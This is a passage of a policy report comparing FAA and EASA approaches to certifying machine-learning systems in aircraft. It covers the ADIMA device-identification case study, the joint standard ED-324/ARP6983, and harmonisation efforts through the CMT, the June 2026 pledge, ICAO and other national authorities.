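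The FAA avoids writing about "trust" in AI, while EASA calls its whole framework AI trustworthiness. The FAA also says that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because treating software as a colleague makes it less clear that the designer is responsible for it and may lead pilots to expect human-like mistakes. Avinash Pinto of the research organisation MITRE similarly said in Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* that pilots need to understand AI as a system with its own modes and malfunctions.

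The choice of words could matter for a virtual co-pilot at EASA's Level 2B, where the pilot and the system can reallocate tasks, though it makes no difference to the runway camera. The FAA wants the designer to specify which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements to the system. It also warns that a pilot cannot reason or negotiate with software. A designer could perhaps satisfy both agencies by fixing the rules for every handover in advance, but that would reduce the flexibility that distinguishes 2B from 2A.

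### ADIMA: both methods on one system

Luettig and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart applied EASA's process and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a system that identifies devices connected to a shared avionics computer. ADIMA measures how a device's voltage varies with the current and compares the curve with those it has learned. The researchers used LEDs of four colours and considered two applications, cabin lighting at DAL D and emergency lighting at DAL A. If ADIMA mistook another device for an LED and sent it commands, it could start a fire. The team classed this failure as catastrophic.

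ADIMA contains two small networks. The first, an autoencoder, compresses a curve and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar curves badly, so a large error is a warning. The typical error was 0.00006 for a healthy LED, 0.001 for a broken one and 0.1 for an unknown device. If the error is small enough, the second network, a classifier, identifies the LED's colour. The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves for training and validation.

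The classifier made no mistakes on those curves, but it misidentified every motor and every empty socket as an LED, usually with 100% confidence. The autoencoder caught these cases but missed a different type of green LED that turned up during temperature tests, because its curve looked like a normal blue LED's.

The team went through the objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. Because ADIMA is hidden from the crew, they put it at Level 3B, although Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and considered the objectives on ethics, human factors and explainability inapplicable. Much of the rest resembled ordinary safety-critical software development, and they could show compliance with many of the objectives.

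The university team left more than a dozen objectives uncovered. Some required formal plans that were outside the project, or independent checks that the team could not provide. Seven do not apply at DAL D but would at DAL A. One of these concerns generalisation bounds, and another requires the developer to verify that the data suit the ODD, though the team knew of no reliable way to decide how much data would be enough. The team also found that the list of objectives changes little between DAL D and DAL A, which weakens EASA's claim to proportionality, at least for simple systems with no user.

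The team's argument for the emergency lighting covered all three Overarching Properties. For intent, they specified the required performance, the ODD and the data. For correctness, they called for tests on the real hardware with real measurements. For innocuity, they proposed checking the model's stability under noise, analysing its sensitivity and explaining every outlier.

The argument had several defeaters. The team could not prove that the ODD was complete, that the data represented it, or that they had thought of every device someone might connect. They had no accepted way to measure whether they had tested enough, and could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour. The unusual green LED shows that these doubts had a practical basis.

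Both methods therefore led to much the same technical gap. EASA's process gave the team more guidance on what to do, while the Overarching Properties made it clearer what the team had not proved. The Overarching Properties also let the team choose evidence that suited a system with no user. But an applicant who uses the Overarching Properties must first persuade the authority to accept the argument, which can complicate certification. The team assessed its own evidence, so the study cannot show whether either agency would have approved ADIMA.

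### The case for each approach

American industry tends to favour the FAA's method. Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years at the FAA, told the panel Evans covered that the method builds on concrete examples instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also calls for starting with low-risk uses and adding rules only to fill genuine gaps. The association wants regulators to judge the whole system rather than the model, leave bias to others, and hold AI to the same safety requirements as conventional systems of equal risk.

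The last demand is reasonable as a safety target but less convincing as an argument against extra evidence, because a trained network lacks the traceability that gives reviewers confidence in conventional software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on the FAA's own research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

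The main advantage of EASA's approach is predictability. A company can estimate its costs from the published objectives, and outsiders can criticise those objectives, as the Stuttgart team did. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing AI to market. But EASA may commit to requirements before anyone has enough experience to know which ones help. Luettig and colleagues describe a "chicken and egg" problem, in which standards depend on established practice but aircraft need certification before that practice can develop.

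The FAA's approach is probably better for a first, low-risk project like Collins's, where both sides are still working out what evidence is useful. For a company planning a vision system over many years, EASA's published objectives seem more helpful, even if some of them change. The FAA could provide much of the same help by publishing its position papers.

### Harmonisation or coexistence

Bezzecchi and colleagues would like the agencies to agree on one process, with two coexisting processes as a fallback. They warn that duplicated certification work could raise costs enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for manufacturers, so they have an interest in avoiding that work, but companies would indeed bear most of the cost.

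To harmonise the two approaches, they recommend finishing the joint standard and having both agencies recognise it. They also suggest special conditions or issue papers that both agencies accept, pilot projects that involve both from an early stage, and open sharing of research such as EASA's MLEAP project. A joint project on something like the runway camera would be especially useful because it would show whether the FAA's six characteristics and EASA's learning assurance lead reviewers to different conclusions about the same network.

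Until the agencies agree, the three engineers want them to publish more detailed issue papers and certification review items for common uses of AI. The engineers also advise manufacturers to build modular machine-learning components and to meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter. For the runway camera, that would mean keeping full records of data and training for EASA while measuring the installed network against the FAA's characteristics. This is more work than either agency requires alone, but much less than collecting the data again after one agency rejects the evidence.

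## The joint standard, bilateral channels, ICAO and other authorities

ED-324/ARP6983 is the most concrete attempt to bring the two approaches together. It is a development standard for machine learning that both agencies could accept as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. It has two numbers because EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together. EUROCAE develops aviation standards for about 500 member organisations, and SAE is an American engineering association that writes standards for aircraft and road vehicles. They set up a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities, including the FAA and EASA.

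The committee began by publishing a "statement of concerns" in April 2021 that explained why existing standards were not enough. It published a common vocabulary in December 2024. Engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the European half of the committee, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

### The machine learning constituent

The standard introduces a new unit of engineering, the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA technical meeting, defines it as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as "a single entity for assurance purposes".

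For the runway camera, the constituent would include the network, the code that crops and rescales each image, and the code that turns the network's output into a runway position. It would exclude the lens and the cockpit display. The rescaling code is included because the network learned from images rescaled in a particular way. If a programmer later changes that code, the network may miss more runways even though each piece of software still meets its own specification.

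Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the standard as a layer between the existing system-level standard, ARP4754B, and the standards for individual pieces of software and electronics. For the camera, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers assess the hazards and decide what the whole system must do, as they would for any equipment. They assign some of the requirements to the constituent.
2. Under ED-324, they refine those requirements, collect and check the data, train the network and verify it.
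3. Programmers implement the trained network under DO-178C. If part of it runs on custom electronics, DO-254 applies to that part.
4. Engineers check that the installed network performs as well as the trained one did. They have to do this in the wider software or system, because a constituent may be spread over several components and no single one contains the whole model.

The older standards stay as they are. The sequence closely resembles EASA's W-shaped process, and the committee uses EASA's term "learning assurance", so a company that has prepared for one process should find much of the other familiar.

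### Limits of the first issue

The first issue of the joint standard covers only supervised learning models that do not change in service. For aircraft, it applies only up to DAL C, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Developers must do the hazard assessment first, and if it puts the constituent above level C, they cannot use the standard.

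The runway camera could therefore qualify if failing to detect a runway only added to the crew's workload, but not if a false detection might lead them to crash.

However, the limit applies to the trained component, and a critical function can contain components at different levels. Under ARP4754B, if a hazardous condition would occur only when two independent components both fail, each can be level C. For a catastrophic condition, normally either one must be level A or both must be level B. A designer could therefore put a level C network alongside a conventional level A system, if the two are independent. This would allow some use of machine learning in critical functions, but a network could not perform such a function alone.

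The first issue of ED-324 also excludes information security and human factors. The committee has set up subgroups for both, and EUROCAE lists reports on these subjects for the end of 2026. EASA's framework covers both, as well as ethics, so a company could follow ED-324 completely and still have a good deal left to demonstrate to EASA.

The joint standard will not cover reinforcement learning before a second issue. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover it is due in June 2027. EASA's proposed Issue 03 already contains guidance on reinforcement learning.

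### The moving publication date

The first SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The European comment period ran from 1 August to mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

Around mid-2025, EUROCAE still listed a publication target of 31 December 2025. By August, the committee was aiming for a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The outcome of the second ballot does not appear to be public.

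The committee is also preparing use cases to show developers how to apply the standard. It planned to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expects them in June 2027. If the standard appears on time, its first users may have to interpret it for six months without those examples.

### Why publication is not enough

Neither agency has to accept a standard just because its own experts helped write it. The FAA would normally recognise ED-324/ARP6983 through an advisory circular, and EASA through its published acceptable means of compliance. Recognition can take a while. DO-178C was published in December 2011, and the FAA recognised it in July 2013, even though it updated a standard the FAA had used for years. Before a new standard is recognised, a company can propose using it for its own project through an issue paper or EASA's equivalent.

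Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has set conditions for recognizing the joint standard. It must keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, follow a model from its requirements to its installation, and reflect a wide range of practice in research and real projects. EASA's main concern is timing, because it plans to adopt its general AI framework and means of compliance in 2027. Publication at the end of 2026 would leave EASA little time to study the final text, and another delay might force it to proceed without the standard.

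The committee's presentation to the FAA reads partly as a reply to the agency's concern that the draft doesn't cover the finished model in enough depth. SAE International and EUROCAE called their approach performance-based and described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This partly answers the concern, since the draft requires developers to verify the trained model and then check the installed version. But the result still depends on representative test data.

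The agencies could also recognise the standard on different terms. For example, the FAA might accept it but ask for separate measurements of its six characteristics on the installed network. For the runway camera, this would mean extra tests and analysis but not a second development process. Manufacturers would be worse off if only EASA recognised the standard, because they would have to negotiate the whole method with the FAA for each project.

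### The Certification Management Team

The FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and Brazil's ANAC use the Certification Management Team (CMT) to settle differences that would otherwise come up in one project after another. Their certification leaders signed its charter in September 2015, according to EASA's *Certification Management Team (CMT)* page.

Under the Certification Management Team's *Collaboration Strategy 2025-2030* (2024), the four authorities intend to agree on common requirements for verifying and validating machine-learning systems in large airliners, along with common means of compliance. They would then move on to other types of aircraft as projects appear.

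Airliners are a slightly odd place to start, since the FAA wants to gain experience on small drones and experimental aircraft. But airliners can also carry low-risk functions, such as the altitude advice from Collins's network, and they are the products manufacturers most need to sell in all four jurisdictions.

The strategy gives no date for the AI goal within its five-year period. It also rules out joint rulemaking. The authorities plan to tell each other about new rules early and to carry out some studies together, but each will still write its own rules, so they are more likely to end up with shared methods than with a single regulation.

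There is little public sign of progress so far. The CMT sets up small teams for specialist problems, and the FAA's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)* page listed three in March 2026. Two dealt with flight-crew alerts and one with errors that can affect several critical systems at once, but none dealt with AI. The work may be going on elsewhere, since the CMT uses these teams partly for subjects its other groups do not cover.

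A cybersecurity recommendation published by the FAA suggests that discussions of international coordination on security could start at the September 2026 meeting of the bilateral agreement's oversight board. The FAA and EASA could also raise AI there.

### Meetings and shared projects

Staff from each agency also hear about the other's work at technical events. The joint committee presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Later that month, Mazdak Hobbi, the FAA's senior representative to the EU, spoke about the agency's progress at EASA's annual AI Days in Cologne. EASA (2025) scheduled a combined half hour for Hobbi and a speaker from the joint committee, which is enough time to give an update but not to work out a common position.

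Companies can carry methods from one agency to the other. Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based flight systems, worked with EASA on two neural network studies that were released in 2020 and 2021 and introduced the W-shaped process. The company then worked with the FAA on a network that guides a small aircraft to a runway, and FAA researchers used the project to examine whether the same process could meet the agency's needs. Neither project was a certification, but both agencies saw one company's methods applied to a problem much like that of the runway camera.

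More recently, at the 2025 AI Days, Boeing presented a study of an AI-based taxiing system carried out under a partnership contract with EASA. If Boeing seeks approval for such a system, it will go to the FAA first and will already know what EASA is likely to ask.

### What the June 2026 pledge covers

On 18 June 2026, at their annual safety conference in Virginia, the two agencies made a joint pledge with ten commitments. The FAA (2026) published the full list. Two of the commitments could help a company with a machine-learning system:

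- streamlining approval of advanced technologies and operations, in order to harmonise certification pathways
- speeding up the safe integration of automated flight-deck technologies.

The other eight are about cooperation under the bilateral agreement, exchanging information on safety oversight, safety management systems, sharing operational data to support rulemaking, portable electronic devices in the cockpit, pilot training, emerging risks such as cyber threats and satellite-navigation interference, and work with other authorities.

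AI does not appear in any of the commitments or elsewhere in the announcement, and EASA's version (2026) has the same commitments. An earlier joint statement, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, gave AI as an example of a rapidly emerging innovation. The omission probably doesn't mean much, because a neural network in a cockpit would count as an advanced technology on any normal reading. A bigger weakness is that the pledge has no deadlines and does not commit either agency to accept particular evidence. The agencies' leaders have promised to meet regularly to review progress, and the next conference is in Cologne in June 2027.

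### ICAO

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts international standards but does not certify aircraft. States put the standards into effect through their own laws and must notify ICAO if their rules differ. An ICAO standard on AI assurance could therefore reach countries that have no detailed agreement with the United States or the EU. It would probably be quite general, because ICAO's airworthiness standards leave most of the technical detail to national authorities.

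No binding ICAO standard on AI assurance appears to exist. Several states pressed for more action at the ICAO Assembly in Montréal in September and October 2025. Singapore presented the most relevant proposal, written with Thailand and co-sponsored by Canada, China and South Korea. The five states asked ICAO to study how AI is used and overseen now, have its expert panels assess the effects on their own fields, and start writing basic guidance for safety-critical uses. Colombia, with support from other Latin American states, asked ICAO to bring regulators and manufacturers together to agree on clear frameworks (ICAO, 2025). European delegations also argued for a global framework, according to ECAC's *Europe at the 42nd ICAO Assembly*.

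Some of the other papers had little to do with approving aircraft. Saudi Arabia wanted ICAO to use AI when developing its standards, and the United Arab Emirates' *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Standardized and Enhanced Aviation Oversight* was about how authorities could use AI in their own work.

ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025) records that some states considered a regulatory framework for AI premature and wanted a strategic vision first. The committee warned against being too prescriptive and left the next steps, which depended partly on extra funding, to ICAO's governing Council. It also kept AI out of the Assembly's resolution on innovation so that the text would not need amending whenever technology changed.

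Several ICAO expert groups are discussing AI, and ICAO staff were planning a study of how it might affect aviation. The Assembly also endorsed an AI task force, which ICAO describes as working on aviation security, the field that deals with threats such as weapons and sabotage. The task force's remit includes "standardized certification frameworks", but ICAO's description does not mention approving aircraft systems.

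The states that called for patience have a reasonable case, because the FAA and EASA have not yet agreed on what evidence they need to certify a neural network. If ICAO acts now, it could easily lock in the wrong requirements or adopt something too vague to help. But smaller authorities have to deal with AI in the meantime, and many cannot develop their own framework.

### Common questions for other authorities

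In September 2026, EASA presented a paper to the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. EASA suggested that they develop common terminology, questions and expectations about evidence, and said it did not expect them to copy one regulatory model unchanged.

Applied to the runway camera, its questions would include:

- What should pilots not use the camera for?
- How did the developer select and label the images?
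- Does the testing cover abnormal and extreme conditions?
- Can the crew realistically take over when something goes wrong?
- How will the operator notice if performance gets worse in service?
- What documents and test evidence does the authority need to see?

EASA also advised authorities to find out where the organisations they oversee already use AI, appoint a contact point or a mixed group of experts, and talk to applicants early without committing themselves.

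A small authority could start using these questions now, and a manufacturer could prepare one set of answers for several countries. But two authorities can ask the same question and disagree about what answer is good enough. One might accept 3,000 test images of wet runways, while another wants 30,000 or a different way of choosing them. Common questions make such disagreements easier to spot, but resolving them would still take something like an agreed means of compliance.

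### Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Transport Canada and ANAC have the most direct influence on what the FAA and EASA agree on, because they share the CMT's AI goal. Canada and Brazil also have large aircraft industries, through Bombardier and Embraer, that would benefit from common methods. Canada's support for Singapore's paper suggests it also wants global guidance.

Brazil has emphasized experiments more. At the ICAO Assembly, it promoted regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets companies try something new under controlled conditions before setting the rules. The proposal covered innovation in general, but it fits the FAA's preference for learning from early projects. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, may also influence later work on the joint standard, since the committee's human-factors subgroup planned to consult it along with the FAA and EASA.

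The UK Civil Aviation Authority left the EASA system at the end of 2020 and is not a member of the CMT. In 2024 it adapted the British government's five AI principles to aviation. The principles cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. Their scope is closer to EASA's idea of trustworthiness than to the FAA's narrower focus on safety, but they are much less detailed than EASA's objectives, and the developer of a runway camera could not design a test programme from them.

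Singapore has asked for guidance in the form of an ICAO circular or manual, which would not bind states as a standard does. Because Singapore imports its airliners, its authority will mostly judge systems that the FAA or EASA has already approved. Guidance would help it understand the evidence behind those approvals without repeating the certification.
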